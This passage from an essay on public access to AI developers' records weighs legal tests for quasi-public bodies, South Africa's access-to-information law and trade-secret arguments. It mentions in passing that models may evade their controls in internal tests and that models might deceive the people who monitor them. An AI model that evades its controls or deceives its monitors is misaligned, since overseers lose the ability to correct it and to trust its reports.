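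In 2015 the tribunal decided that they did. The companies could enter private land and drill into it, and a minister could authorise them to buy land from owners who didn't want to sell. They could also ban hosepipe use during a shortage, and ignoring the ban was a crime.

The companies argued that a private firm could get similar results by agreement, for example by paying a landowner for the right to lay a pipe. The tribunal answered that under private law the landowner can refuse, hold out for a higher price, insist on a different route or make the company wait until after the harvest. A water company can override all of these objections. This power is valuable even when the company rarely uses it, because the landowner negotiates knowing that the company can compel them.

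The tribunal refused to ask whether these powers belonged by nature to the state, because ideas about what the state should do had changed too much between 1900, 1950 and 2000. This makes the test easier to apply to a new industry, since nobody has to show that governments used to do the work, only that the law lets the company do things to people without their consent.

During the case, the companies' lawyer said the companies might have to consider asking for legislation to remove the powers that made them public authorities. This possibility makes the argument from delegated power fairer to the company, because openness is one of the conditions of a legal privilege, and a company that finds it too burdensome can try to give the privilege up.

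A company with special powers must answer requests for all the environmental information it holds, even information unrelated to its public service. But Ferguson shows that few other private bodies are likely to qualify. Poplar, a housing association with about 9,000 homes in East London, had some powers that ordinary landlords lack. A tribunal nevertheless ruled in 2019 that it was not a public authority, because no specific national law had entrusted it with public administration. The tribunal thought this reading artificially narrow but considered itself bound by earlier decisions.

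According to the Scottish Government's *Freedom of Information International Review*, Scottish ministers may extend freedom of information law to a private body that appears to carry out public functions, or that has a contract to provide a service for which a public authority is responsible. The law then covers only the public part of the body's work. By the time of the review, ministers had used this power twice, to cover private prisons, some schools, and bodies that run sports and cultural services for councils.

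When Scottish ministers consider extending the law to a body, they look at factors including how much public funding it receives, whether it has "extensive or monopolistic powers" that it would otherwise lack, and whether outsourcing has taken away a right to information that the public used to have. A designated private body knows in advance what it must do, whereas Woodstock Academy found out from a court. But if ministers never designate a company, it can do public work for years without any duty to answer requests.

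### Power that nobody delegated

A company can also gain power over people without the state specially granting it. Estonia's information law addresses this to a small degree. According to the Scottish Government, the law requires a company that dominates its market to disclose its prices and conditions of supply, and any changes to them.

The US Supreme Court went further in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), although the case was about free speech, not records. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned the town of Chickasaw, including its streets and shops. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was charged with trespassing for handing out leaflets there. The company relied on the rule that the First Amendment restrains only the government. The court held that a company that runs a town must respect free speech as any other town must. Columbia Journalism Review calls the ruling narrow, but the court did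 give more weight to the company's control of the town than to its private ownership.

The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a similar argument about AI. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, summarises his account of "automatic authorities", automated systems that exercise power by largely determining what people may know and have, and what their options will be. A search engine has this power when it ranks sources on a medical question, and so does hiring software that rejects an applicant before a person has read the application. Lazar argues that whoever designs and deploys such a system owes the people subject to it an explanation good enough for a reasonable person to tell whether the system governs them legitimately.

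This duty would come from the power itself, so it would not depend on a charter, a subsidy or a statute. It would also require less than a freedom-of-information law, because a company would not have to open its files to anyone who asks. Abiri suggests that where a company can't explain each decision, it could publish stable principles for the whole system, send short letters giving reasons for important decisions and let people challenge the results.

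But a reasonable person could not judge a system from its principles alone. If a developer publishes a rule that its model must refuse to help with illegal surveillance, readers would also need to know how often the model breaks that rule. The duty Lazar describes therefore seems to extend to some test results and records of failures, at least when people already use the model or others use it to make decisions about them.

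Abiri is more concerned with who makes the rules. Abiri calls power legitimate when the people subject to it believe it is rightful, and argues that people may reject even a well-behaved AI system if they do not accept its maker's right to govern them. Companies have tried to earn that acceptance by copying public institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts and publishes the reasons for its rulings. Abiri thinks such a board can make a company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify the company having that power in the first place.

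*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) makes the same criticism of an AI developer. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants its model Claude to have. Abiri praises the document's seriousness and its openness about the company's intentions, but points out that publishing it does not make the company accountable to the people it affects. Anthropic decided what the document should say. In an earlier experiment, the company asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model, and their list overlapped with the company's own by only about half. Abiri notes that the 2026 document does not mention the experiment. The document also does not fully apply to some specialised models, and Anthropic has said that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it.

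Abiri's argument supports openness less directly than Lazar's does. If the problem is that no public body authorised the company's power, publishing every test result would not solve it. Abiri wants public institutions to write or approve the rules. Openness would help people bring that about, because they can hardly challenge rules they have never seen. What people accept also differs from what a company owes them. A developer could win public acceptance through good advertising, or lose it through a false rumour, without any change in its moral duties.

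### Applying the tests to a frontier developer

A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic meets almost none of the legal conditions, but does meet part of Lazar's.

| Test | Condition | Does a frontier developer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Performs a governmental function | Mostly no. Selling general-purpose models is ordinary business, though some government work comes closer |
| Connecticut | Depends on government funding | Very probably not, given its commercial customers and investors |
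| Connecticut | Government regulates it or takes part in its work | Slightly, through state AI laws and government contracts |
| Connecticut | Government created it | No. Private founders did |
| *Fish Legal* | Law entrusts it with a public service | No |
| *Fish Legal* | Law gives it special powers | No. Its powers come from contract and ownership |
| Scotland | Has functions of a public nature | Not in its general business |
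| Scotland | Has a contract to provide an authority's own service | Only where it has signed one |
| Estonia | Dominates its market | Possibly, but it would owe only prices and conditions of supply |
| Lazar | Determines what people may know | Yes, to a large extent |
| Lazar | Determines what people may have | Partly, along with the companies and agencies that use its models |
| Lazar | Determines what people's options will be | Unproven |

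Governmental function is the hardest of the legal factors to decide. According to Abiri, US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during strikes on Iran in 2026. Few activities are more governmental than choosing military targets. But a company that sells the armed forces a tool, such as radar, does not usually take over their function. The comparison with radar becomes less convincing as officers leave more of their judgments to a model.

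The same episode suggests how independent a developer can be. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance of Americans. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Under *Fish Legal*, a private company can also be classified as a public authority if it provides public services under state control, without real autonomy. Even the heavily regulated water companies had too much autonomy to meet that test, and a developer that can refuse the Defense Department surely would too.

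Under Connecticut's regulation factor, the less a legislature regulates developers, the less they resemble public agencies and the weaker the case for requiring them to disclose their records. The public would then get little openness where it already gets little protection from regulation. The factor makes sense for a school that has become part of the state's education system, but it is a poor guide to whether an independent company has too much power.

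Private AI developers clearly lack special powers. A developer can close a user's account or change overnight what its model will do, and either decision may upset many people. But it can't enter their homes, take their land or make it a crime to disobey. Because it has no special privileges, it also can't escape a duty of openness by giving them up, as the water companies considered doing.

Government contracts could create a duty of openness for part of a developer's work. Suppose a Scottish council paid a developer to decide who gets public housing. Ministers could designate the company for that work, and applicants could then ask for records of how the model ranked them, subject to exemptions. They would have no right to see safety tests on a model that the company had not released.

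Lazar's test is easier to meet. Moini puts OpenAI's audience at 910 million people a week, and the company's decisions about what its models will say affect what many of those people learn. Its power over what people may have is less direct, because a bank still decides whom to lend to even if it uses a model to assess applicants. But the model may favour some applicants in ways the bank did not choose, and then the developer shares responsibility.

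Under these legal tests, the public therefore has no general claim to a developer's records. Any wider duty of openness has to be based on the moral argument about power that nobody delegated.

### Whether imposing risk is a kind of governing

The main objection is that AI developers mostly impose risks on people, which is different from governing them. If putting many people at risk counted as governing them, airlines and dam operators would be governments too. An accident at a chemical plant can kill people in the next town who never agreed to live with the danger, but the plant's owners don't govern the town. The owners must take care and pay for the damage they do, and the law can make them report chemical releases, but they have these duties because the chemicals are dangerous.

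This objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to see a developer's most alarming records. None of Lazar's three kinds of power describes the danger from a model that evades its controls in an internal test, because the model has not affected what anyone outside the company may read or whether they get a loan.

People who believe that developers have public power can reply that these companies not only create danger but also set terms that others cannot refuse. A chemical company doesn't tell its neighbours which questions they may ask or whether they qualify for a job. If a person's employer, bank and doctor all rely on the same model, that person has to live with its rules even without an account. They are in a similar position to the landowner in *Fish Legal*, who could not stop the water company from laying its pipe. But the developer got its power from other people's decisions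 to use its product, not from a statute as the water company did.

The reply depends on how much choice people have. Relevant facts include how many decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits pass through a few developers' models, and whether people can insist on a decision made without them. Researchers could also study what happens when a developer changes its model's rules. If banks can undo the change in their own settings, or switch easily to a competitor with different rules, the developer's terms are not binding. Running the same loan applications through the model before and after an update would show how much the developer's choices affected the results.

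The evidence so far is suggestive at best. Moini describes an OpenAI outage in June 2025 that lasted about 12 hours and disrupted customer-service tools that other businesses had built on its models. The outage shows that those businesses depend on OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI governs them, just as a power cut doesn't show that the power company governs its customers. It also doesn't show whether customers could switch if they disliked the terms.

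The military's experience with Claude is better evidence that users can find it hard to leave. According to Abiri, US forces kept using the model after a government-wide ban because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. If the Pentagon could not leave quickly, a hospital or a small business might find it even harder. But the Pentagon was planning to phase the model out, so its exit was slow and awkward, but it could still leave. It was also an unusual customer with unusual systems, so this one case doesn't show that ordinary users are unable to leave.

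Even strong evidence that people cannot refuse would mainly support openness about models in public use. It would justify publishing the rules those models are meant to follow, the reasons for the rules, and evidence of how well the models follow the rules. It would be a weaker reason to publish records about a model that only the developer's staff can use.

A different reply covers those internal records better. In many dangerous industries, a public body decides how much risk is acceptable. A regulator licenses a nuclear plant, for example, and the operator must follow the licence's conditions. If no public body has set such a limit for unreleased AI models, the developer decides how much risk everyone else must bear, which is a decision governments usually make, even if the company has no wish to govern. A chemical manufacturer that keeps within legal limits isn't making the same decision,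 because legislators or regulators chose the limits.

However, the chemical industry also existed before anyone regulated it, and early manufacturers chose their own limits. The natural remedy was for legislators to set those limits, and few people would say that the manufacturers had been governing until then. Still, the argument gives the public a reasonable claim to know what level of risk a developer has accepted on its behalf, and which tests the company relied on to conclude that its model was within that level. That claim would weaken if a legislature set the limit, since voters could then hold the legislators responsible for it.

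## The view that the public's need for information decides, whoever holds it

On this view, people are entitled to information because they need it to vote, protect their health or exercise some other right, and they need it just as much when a company has it as when a ministry does. Someone can therefore think that AI developers owe the public their safety records while denying that they work for the public or govern anyone.

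Peled and Rabin give four arguments for open government. Two of them, the political-democratic and the instrumental, support this view because neither requires the holder of the information to be the public's trustee.

### From need to duty

The political-democratic argument, that voters need information to judge their government, also applies to private bodies, because they can hold records about the government. If a consultancy had written the Pentagon's forecast of troop levels in Iraq and kept the only copy, voters would have needed it just as much. Voters also judge how a government deals with private activity, and they can hardly tell whether it is right to leave unreleased AI models unregulated if they don't know what those models do.

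The instrumental argument applies to companies even more easily. A worker with lung disease may need the employer's dust measurements to claim compensation, just as someone who has lost a state benefit needs the agency's file.

Applied to AI developers, the argument runs as follows:

1. People have rights to vote and to protect their lives and health.
2. They cannot use these rights properly without certain information.
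3. Anyone who has a right also has a claim to the information they need to use it, unless there is a strong enough reason to withhold it.
4. Some of the information people need about AI exists only in developers' records.
5. People therefore have a claim to that information, with the same exception.
6. If only one party can meet a claim, that party has a duty to meet it.
7. Developers therefore have a duty to disclose the information, unless there is a strong enough reason to withhold it.

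Steps 2 and 6 are the most doubtful. Step 2 leaves open how much voters need to know. Step 6 is false as a general rule, because a patient may need a kidney that only one stranger can give, and few people would say the stranger has a duty to give it. Sharing information is usually a smaller sacrifice, since the holder keeps a copy. But it can still be expensive or dangerous, and need alone may not explain why this particular holder must accept that burden.

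### How much voters need to know

In *On citizens' right to information*, Marciel (2023) argues that citizens have a moral right to be well informed, which means being offered the information they need to make competent political decisions. He distinguishes this right from freedom of information, which covers only what public institutions hold. During the Covid pandemic, for example, freedom-of-information laws let people ask for their government's vaccine contracts, but to judge which policies to support, they also needed to know about the virus.

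Marciel justifies the right partly by people's interests. Each citizen has an interest in understanding which policies would be best for them, and in other citizens being well informed, because everyone has to live with the policies that voters support. He also derives the right from other rights people already have. A vote expresses someone's own choice only if they had a fair chance to learn what they were choosing between, and a democracy may not survive if its citizens are easy to mislead.

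People have a stake in what others know, which helps explain why a developer might owe information to people who never use its models. Someone who never reads a safety report still benefits if enough other voters, or the journalists they rely on, read it.

How much information the public needs depends on what one expects of voters. Marciel contrasts two theories. The economist Joseph Schumpeter wanted voters only to choose between competing elites every few years and then let the winners govern. Such voters need to know whether the candidates are competent, and an AI model's test results would rarely help them judge that. Under deliberative theories, such as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's, citizens should weigh the reasons for and against a policy. A citizen weighing a proposed ban on training larger models would want to know how often existing models had evaded their controls.

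Even on the more demanding theory, voters need only some of what is in a developer's files. The number and severity of control failures are relevant to whether the law should intervene, but an argument between two engineers usually isn't, and no voter needs instructions for reproducing a dangerous result. The political-democratic argument therefore supports publishing findings, with enough evidence for outside experts to check them, more than it supports opening whole files.

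### Who has to provide it

Marciel places the main duties on journalists and the state. Journalists should find and explain what citizens need to know. The state should create the conditions for good journalism, partly by being open about its own work. Citizens don't have to work out which documents to request. Marciel considers the worry that a citizen could then sue *The New York Times* for not publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He answers that the right is moral and need not be enforceable in court.

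Companies have only a small part in this account. Marciel suggests that people who hold politically important information but cannot reach a large audience should tell journalists, and that whistleblowing may be an example. This duty fits a worried engineer better than the engineer's employer, which can reach millions through its own website. He also suggests a duty not to hinder journalists or obstruct citizens' access to such information. A developer that threatened to sue employees for talking to reporters might breach this duty, but it is less clear that a developer would breach it by merely keeping quiet.

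The Dutch legal philosopher Mark Bovens argues in *Information Rights* that citizens need information rights in addition to their civil, political and social rights. "Primary" rights would give them access to government information, and "secondary" rights would give them help in reaching channels such as the internet. "Tertiary" rights would apply between citizens and private organisations.

Bovens argues that software companies, insurers, media groups and other private organisations often affect public life more than governments do, so they should be accountable to others besides their shareholders. He thinks this is especially important where an industry regulates itself and its rules affect outsiders. That description fits AI developers that decide for themselves how dangerous a model may be.

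So far, this resembles the argument from private power, but Bovens also argues from need. He treats information as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary social good, something people need no matter what they want to do with their lives. He concludes that private ownership need not prevent the state from redistributing information. He would sometimes make private organisations open their studies or archives, for example when the contents are crucial to a democratic debate.

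Bovens calls these rights tertiary because the state's role would be limited to creating a legal framework. A statute would set out what citizens could request, what organisations had to disclose and how to appeal to a court. Until the legislature passed one, citizens would have no definite claim to enforce. A Dutch constitutional commission that drew on an earlier version of Bovens's paper proposed a constitutional right that covered only government information.

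In *Sunlight Where It's Needed*, Peled asks whether the arguments for open government also apply to companies. He rejects the assumption that a company may do as it likes with its information unless a narrow law makes it report a particular item. He expects a general duty of disclosure to do minimal harm to companies' own rights. After comparing models from the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and South Africa, he concludes that most still treat disclosure as the exception, and that they fall short of what modern corporate activity requires.

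If disclosure were the rule, a developer would have to justify withholding a test result, as a US agency already must. Showing that disclosure does little harm to a company's rights would remove an objection to this rule, but it would not explain why outsiders have a claim to the result.

### South Africa's law

South Africa is the clearest legal test of this view because its constitution makes access to privately held information depend on need. Section 32(1)(a) gives everyone a right to any information that the state holds. Section 32(1)(b) extends this right to information that another person holds, if it is "required for the exercise or protection of any rights".

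South Africa's *Promotion of Access to Information Act* (2000) puts both rights into effect. According to its preamble, the system of government before 1994 created a "secretive and unresponsive culture in public and private bodies" that often led to abuses of power.

Someone who asks a public body for a record does not have to show that they need it. Section 50 sets three conditions for getting a record from a private body:

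- the requester requires the record to exercise or protect a right
- the requester has followed the Act's procedures
- no ground for refusal applies

The requester must name the right on a form and explain why they require the record. Any company counts as a private body, whether or not it has public funding or special powers. Individuals count only in their business or professional capacity. The head of the company has 30 days to decide and can extend the deadline once by up to 30 days. If the head does not answer in time, the law treats the request as refused. The requester can then complain to the Information Regulator, a public watchdog, or go to court.

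The main grounds for refusal are:

| What disclosure would involve | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| Unreasonably revealing someone else's personal information | Must refuse |
| Revealing another party's trade secrets or sensitive commercial information | Must refuse |
| Breaching an agreement to keep another party's information confidential | Must refuse |
| Endangering someone's life or physical safety | Must refuse |
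| Releasing legally privileged material | Must refuse, unless the person entitled to the privilege has waived it |
| Weakening the security of property or computer systems, or methods of protecting the public | May refuse |
| Revealing the company's own trade secrets or sensitive commercial information | May refuse |
| Seriously disadvantaging research | May refuse for its own research, and must refuse for another party's |

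If only part of a record falls under one of these grounds, the company must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part.

The Act also makes two exceptions for dangers to the public. Under the first, a company cannot cite its commercial interests to withhold the results of product or environmental tests that would reveal a serious risk to public safety or the environment. This exception does not cover preliminary tests that the company ran only to develop its testing methods.

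Second, section 70 overrides every ground in the table when two conditions hold. The record must reveal evidence of a substantial breach of the law or of an "imminent and serious public safety or environmental risk". The public interest in disclosure must also clearly outweigh the harm that the ground for refusal is meant to prevent.

Fear of commercial harm may not be enough to justify withholding records. Pressportal's *Transparency prevails* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal ordered the state electricity company Eskom to release records because Eskom had not shown that the commercial harm it feared was likely. Eskom is a public body, but the Act protects private companies' commercial information in similar terms.

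Rwanda's access-to-information law of 2013 also covers private bodies whose activities are connected with the public interest or with human rights and freedoms. Access there depends on what kind of work the company does, which is closer to the tests for quasi-public bodies. South Africa's approach is closer to the argument from need, because access depends on why a particular person needs a particular record.

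### Party donors and a steelworks

South African courts have had to decide what counts as needing a record. The Institute for Democracy in South Africa (Idasa) went to court to make the four largest political parties disclose who their major donors were, how much each had given and on what conditions. The Mail & Guardian, in *Landmark ruling on party funding* (2005), reported that Judge Griesel of the Cape High Court dismissed the case in April 2005.

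The parties counted as private bodies with respect to their donation records, so Idasa had to pass the section 50 test. The newspaper's *ANC's party funding 'about-turn'* (2005) reported that the judge called Idasa's arguments "compelling" but thought the Act did not allow him to grant the request. He believed that Parliament was better equipped than a court to regulate donations. A later article, *Time is right to discuss detail of political donation* (2005), made clear that he did not mean to rule against disclosure in principle.

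The Democratic Alliance, one of the four parties, welcomed the ruling. Many of its donors feared that the governing African National Congress would deny them contracts if it learned their names. Voters' need for a record can therefore conflict with donors' freedom to support the opposition.

The campaign group My Vote Counts took the issue to court. The Constitutional Court of South Africa (2015) dismissed its first case because Parliament had already passed an access-to-information law, which the group should have challenged directly. Four judges dissented. The group then challenged the law and won.

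In *My Vote Counts NPC v Minister of Justice and Correctional Services* (2018), the court held that the right to vote implies a right to cast an informed vote, and that voters need to know who funds parties and independent candidates. It found the Act invalid to the extent that it did not provide for this information to be recorded, preserved and reasonably accessible. Chief Justice Mogoeng pointed out that a right of access achieves little if whoever holds the information can choose not to record it or can destroy the record. The court gave Parliament 18 months to correct the law. Parties must now record donations above a threshold and the donors' identities, make these records available every quarter and keep them for at least five years.

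The judgment strongly supports the view that voters' needs can justify disclosure by a private body. But the court relied heavily on the fact that political parties seek public office, which AI developers do not. The ruling is therefore more helpful to a voter who wants to know which parties a developer funds than to one who wants to see its test results.

A case about pollution is closer to AI safety. ArcelorMittal South Africa produced 90% of the country's steel products. The Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance, a voluntary association, asked the company for its environmental "Master Plan" and for records about a site where the company had dumped hazardous waste.

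The plan drew on specialist studies from 2000 to 2002 and set out a 20-year clean-up of the company's Vanderbijlpark steelworks, at an estimated cost of about 1.3 billion rand. According to a 2003 summary that the alliance quoted, groundwater contamination posed an unacceptable risk inside the site and a potentially unacceptable one beyond it.

The company first asked how the alliance knew of the plan's "alleged existence", although its own annual reports had mentioned the plan. It later refused both requests and argued in court that the plan was outdated and scientifically flawed. It also accused the alliance of setting itself up as a parallel regulator.

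South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal unanimously rejected these arguments in *Company Secretary of Arcelormittal South Africa v Vaal Environmental Justice Alliance* (2014). It read "required" as "reasonably required" in the circumstances. Outsiders could use even an outdated plan as a baseline for checking the company's later claims, and could examine the alleged flaws for themselves.

The alliance could rely on the constitutional right to an environment that does not harm people's health or well-being, and on environmental laws that promote public participation. It had also tried and failed to get the documents from regulators. The court accepted that the principle of open decision-making applied mainly to the state, but thought the principle must also apply to companies whose activities affect the environment and so the public interest. The court also repeated an earlier warning against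 forcing companies to open their books over alleged minor errors.

ArcelorMittal's conduct, as well as the need for the information, helped the alliance win. The company had a history of pollution, which the court considered important, and it had publicly promised to work with environmental groups, including the alliance. The judgment gives much less guidance on a request to someone who had data about the pollution but played no part in it.

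### Asking a developer for its tests

Suppose a frontier developer sells one model in South Africa and uses a more capable one only inside the company. It has assessed whether each model could break into the control systems of an electricity network. A Johannesburg resident asks for both assessments.

The resident first has to name a right. The right to life is an obvious choice, since a long power cut can shut down hospitals and water pumps. Explaining why the resident requires the assessments is harder, because one person could not prevent an attack just by knowing the results. A better reason would be that the resident plans to ask a court or regulator to restrict the model and needs evidence. ArcelorMittal argued that the alliance should enforce environmental law instead of requesting records, but the court thought this put "the cart before the horse", because people often need information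 before they can go to court.

The resident would still have a weaker case than the alliance did. Inspectors had already found serious pollution at ArcelorMittal's waste site, and the environmental laws that encouraged public participation would not obviously cover a cyberattack. The resident's case would be stronger if the developer's models had already broken into someone's systems, or if the company had publicly described the danger as serious.

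The resident could instead rely on the right to vote, arguing that nobody can judge AI policy without such assessments. Or the resident could rely on freedom of expression, like the journalists and academics discussed in *My Vote Counts*. In South Africa, that freedom includes receiving and sharing information. The court accepted that argument for party funding because the information was essential to elections. If courts accepted it for every political subject, people could claim to require almost any record, and section 50 would exclude very little.

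If the resident did pass the test, the developer could withhold details that would help an attacker. It could also claim that the assessments contained trade secrets or sensitive research. It would then have to release whatever it could reasonably separate from that material, which might include the overall findings.

For the model on sale, the exception for product tests would stop the developer from relying on its commercial interests if the assessment revealed a serious risk to public safety. The developer could still refuse on security or research grounds. To overcome those, the resident would need section 70, which requires the risk to be imminent as well as serious. Evidence that the model can already shut down a power station might be enough, but a prediction that a future version could do so probably would not.

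The internal model is a harder case. The Act defines a public safety risk as one associated with:

- a product or service available to the public
- a substance that someone releases into the environment or intends for consumption
- public transport
- an installation or manufacturing process, or a substance used in it

An internal model is not available to the public. A lawyer might argue that the data centre running it is an installation, but the wording suggests that legislators had factories in mind. If that argument failed, the product-test exception would not apply, and the resident could use section 70 only by showing that the assessment revealed a substantial breach of the law.

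The Act might also not cover the records. It applies to records that a private body possesses or controls, and a developer's South African sales office may not control test results held at the company's headquarters abroad.

The resident therefore has some chance of getting the main findings about the model on sale, but much less chance of getting those about the internal one. This is an odd result for a law based on need, because outsiders can test a model that is on sale but depend on the developer for information about an internal one. A legislature could correct this by extending the definition of public safety risk to dangerous systems that a company uses but does not sell. That would still not guarantee access, since many South African companies have yet to comply with the Act.

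### Scientists, journalists and private citizens

Many people besides AI developers have information that voters could use. An epidemiologist may have unpublished results relevant to vaccine policy. A reporter may know which official leaked a document, and a minister's neighbour may have overheard a revealing conversation. If the public's need alone created a duty, all of them would have to disclose what they know.

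Defenders of the view can answer that the public's need creates only a presumption of disclosure, which the reporter's promise to a source or the minister's privacy might outweigh. But the epidemiologist and the neighbour would still have to justify their silence to strangers, although private people do not normally need permission to keep quiet. A better answer would explain why they never had such a duty. The duty might apply only to people who have created a risk, to those who alone hold the information, or to corporations.

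Someone who creates a risk has a stronger duty to warn others than someone who only notices it. A person who digs a hole in a road has to put up a sign, but a passer-by who sees the hole may have no duty to warn anyone. The developer is like the person who dug the hole, while the epidemiologist, the reporter and the neighbour are like the passer-by. This also helps to explain why a developer might have to inform the whole public. It has to warn whoever its model endangers, so a private message is enough if that is one agency, but not if it is everyone.

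But a duty based on creating risk would leave out some information that voters need. An outside laboratory that found a model dangerous would not have to disclose its results, even if nobody else had them. A developer would not have to publish its forecasts of how many jobs its models will replace, unless job losses counted as a relevant risk.

A warning can also be much shorter than a record. Someone who digs a hole in a road has to warn people about it but does not have to publish the plans for the roadworks. People need the record mainly when they have reason to doubt what the company tells them. ArcelorMittal said it had dealt with many of the problems in its Master Plan, and the court thought releasing the plan would let others check that claim.

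Being the only holder also matters because it can explain why a duty falls on one party instead of another, though not why there is a duty at all. A strong swimmer who is alone on a beach with a drowning child has a duty that they might not have if a lifeguard were there. A developer is in a similar position when it has the only evidence about an unreleased model. But the epidemiologist may also have the only copy of some data, and the reporter may be the only person who knows the source. And if the duty applied only to sole holders, a company could escape it by giving a copy to one friendly official without informing the public.

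Limiting the duty to corporations would exempt the neighbour. Companies have no friendships or family life to protect, and they have staff who can handle requests. South Africa's Act similarly limits its coverage of individuals. But many newspapers and universities are corporations, and a reporter's source needs protection whether or not a company owns the newspaper. A very rich person could also train a dangerous model without forming a company. Corporate status makes disclosure less intrusive but does not give anyone a claim to the information.

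The duty is most convincing when these conditions are combined. A company that has created a danger to everyone, and has the only evidence of it, owes the public much more than a scientist with useful data does, mostly because the company created the danger. Taking that responsibility into account makes the view more plausible, but it also means that need no longer decides the matter by itself. Need is still the reason the information should reach the public, but the company should be the one to provide it because it is responsible for the danger.

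### A claim on the company or on the state

Even if people need the information, their claim may be on the state, which would then have to obtain it from companies. Children's need for an education, for example, obliges the state to make sure there are schools, but it does not give them a claim on the nearest teacher. Marciel compares the right to be well informed with social rights such as education and health care, and Bovens thinks that tertiary rights mainly oblige the state to pass laws.

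South African courts have recognised both kinds of claim. In the ArcelorMittal case, they ordered the company to hand over the records. The alliance had pointed out that government departments lacked the resources to monitor every plant, and the court did not require it to leave the monitoring to them. In *My Vote Counts*, the court ordered Parliament to change the law. Mogoeng also asked whether the state might be best placed to hold certain information so that everyone who needed it could get it, but he left that question to Parliament.

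Both rulings depended on section 32, and the US Constitution has no equivalent. An American's need for a developer's test results therefore supports only a moral claim to them, unless a statute creates a legal right.

There are good reasons to treat the public's claim to information as a claim on the state. A legislature can decide once what everybody needs to know, so courts don't have to examine each requester's reasons. It can keep dangerous details out of what is published. It can also require companies to run tests and keep the results, which a right to see existing records would not do.

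However, if people needed the information to vote, the state would also have to publish what it learned, since confidential reports would not inform them.

The state may also fail to act, since a government that relies on a developer's models, or hopes they will make the country richer, may not want to publish bad news about them. The developer's duty is then stronger, just as the swimmer's duty is stronger when there is no lifeguard. Once a public body reliably collects and publishes the information, the developer has less reason to publish it separately.

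Even a government willing to require disclosure may not know what to ask for. If a developer discovers a new kind of failure, it may be the only one able to tell legislators and voters that the failure exists, so it owes the public at least that fact. It is less clear that the developer must also publish the full test results when no law requires it, because once people know about the danger, the legislature can decide how much more the company should disclose.

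## The case for business confidentiality

People who base a company's duty of openness on the public's need still let it withhold information when it has a strong enough reason. Companies can offer several reasons, which apply to different records. A strong reason to guard a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, may not justify hiding what the model did wrong.

### Bok on secrets

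In *Secrets* (1982), a study of concealment in settings from the confessional to the army, the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that every lie needs a justification but some secrets need none. In her account, which Lee reproduces in *Bok*, people protect their identity, plans, actions and property by controlling what others know about them. She thought that people with no such control could not stay sane or free.

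Bok saw that the case for personal secrecy is hard to extend to companies, which have plans and property but no sanity to protect. According to *Speaking Prose All Along* (1990), a review essay on secrets in law, she wrote that neither privacy nor personal autonomy could by itself "easily be expanded" to fit both a lone entrepreneur and a large corporation. She also distrusted secrecy in groups. In *To Tell Or Not to Tell*, a 1983 review of her book, King reports Bok's view that groups which keep important matters from outside discussion often become self-important and judge badly.

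Caulfield (2021), in *None of Your Business Ethics*, defends corporate secrecy without claiming that companies have privacy or autonomy. Suppose a customer calls Apple's architect and asks how many lamps there are in its headquarters. The architect knows the answer and could give it without losing anything, but most people would think she may refuse. If secrecy always needed a reason, she would have to answer. Caulfield concludes that the person who wants the information has to give a reason for disclosing it.

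Caulfield calls this a privilege, not a right. A right to secrecy would limit what other people may do, such as by forbidding them to pry. A privilege means only that the company does no wrong by keeping quiet, so it gives the company no grounds to object if a legislature orders it to speak. The lamp example also works because nobody is worse off for not knowing the number. Caulfield compares disclosure to helping someone in trouble, which a firm may have to do in some cases but not in general. People endangered by a model can give a reason for disclosure that the caller could not, and a developer needs a positive reason for secrecy to refuse them.

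### Returns on research

Developers spend heavily to find out how to train better models. If rivals could read the results, they could sell an equally good model for less, because they would not have to recover the cost of the research. Investors would then have little reason to pay for the next discovery, and the public would go without it.

Lemley (2015) defends trade secrets on the grounds that legal protection encourages people to invent things and lets them sell what they invent. A small laboratory can hardly sell a training method without describing it to a potential buyer, who could then use it without paying if the law didn't protect it. Patents protect inventions too, but an applicant has to publish the invention, and a developer might never find out that a rival was using its method inside a private data centre.

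The case for confidentiality applies to much of what developers know. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists what trade secrets can include, such as model architecture, training data, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability might qualify.

Business confidentiality is a poor reason for hiding incident records. Developers don't need the prospect of profit to keep these records, because they would track failures for their own purposes anyway. Lyndon (1993), in *Secrecy and Innovation in Tort Law and Regulation*, a study of chemical pollution, adds that information about a chemical's effects may be worth most to a company when few people have it, but is most useful to doctors and researchers when it circulates freely.

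Confidentiality is harder to justify for safety methods. Suppose a developer finds an inexpensive way to stop models deceiving the people who monitor them. If it keeps the method to itself, it gains an advantage while its rivals' models remain dangerous. Lyndon saw the same problem with techniques for reducing waste, which firms have reason to hide because the techniques also cut costs. One remedy she suggested was a special patent to encourage research on cleaner technology. A legislature could similarly reward developers for publishing safety methods, so developers' need to earn a return is a better reason to pay them for this knowledge than to let them hide it.

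### Property in trade secrets

The property argument, which does not depend on incentives, is that a company owns what it works out just as it owns a machine it builds, and that other people's wish to use either gives them no claim to it. Publishing a secret also harms its owner more than borrowing a machine would, because publication destroys the secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, so forced disclosure can be a taking.

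But a trade secret is unusual property. As Lyndon explains, the owner can generally act only against someone who got the secret by improper means, such as fraud or a breach of confidence. A rival may discover it independently or work it out by taking the product apart, and two firms can each have rights in the same secret. The law grew largely out of rules about fair dealing. In 1820, for example, an English court stopped someone from using a secret obtained through a breach of trust. Rules against unfair dealing do not obviously give a company a right to withhold information from the public.

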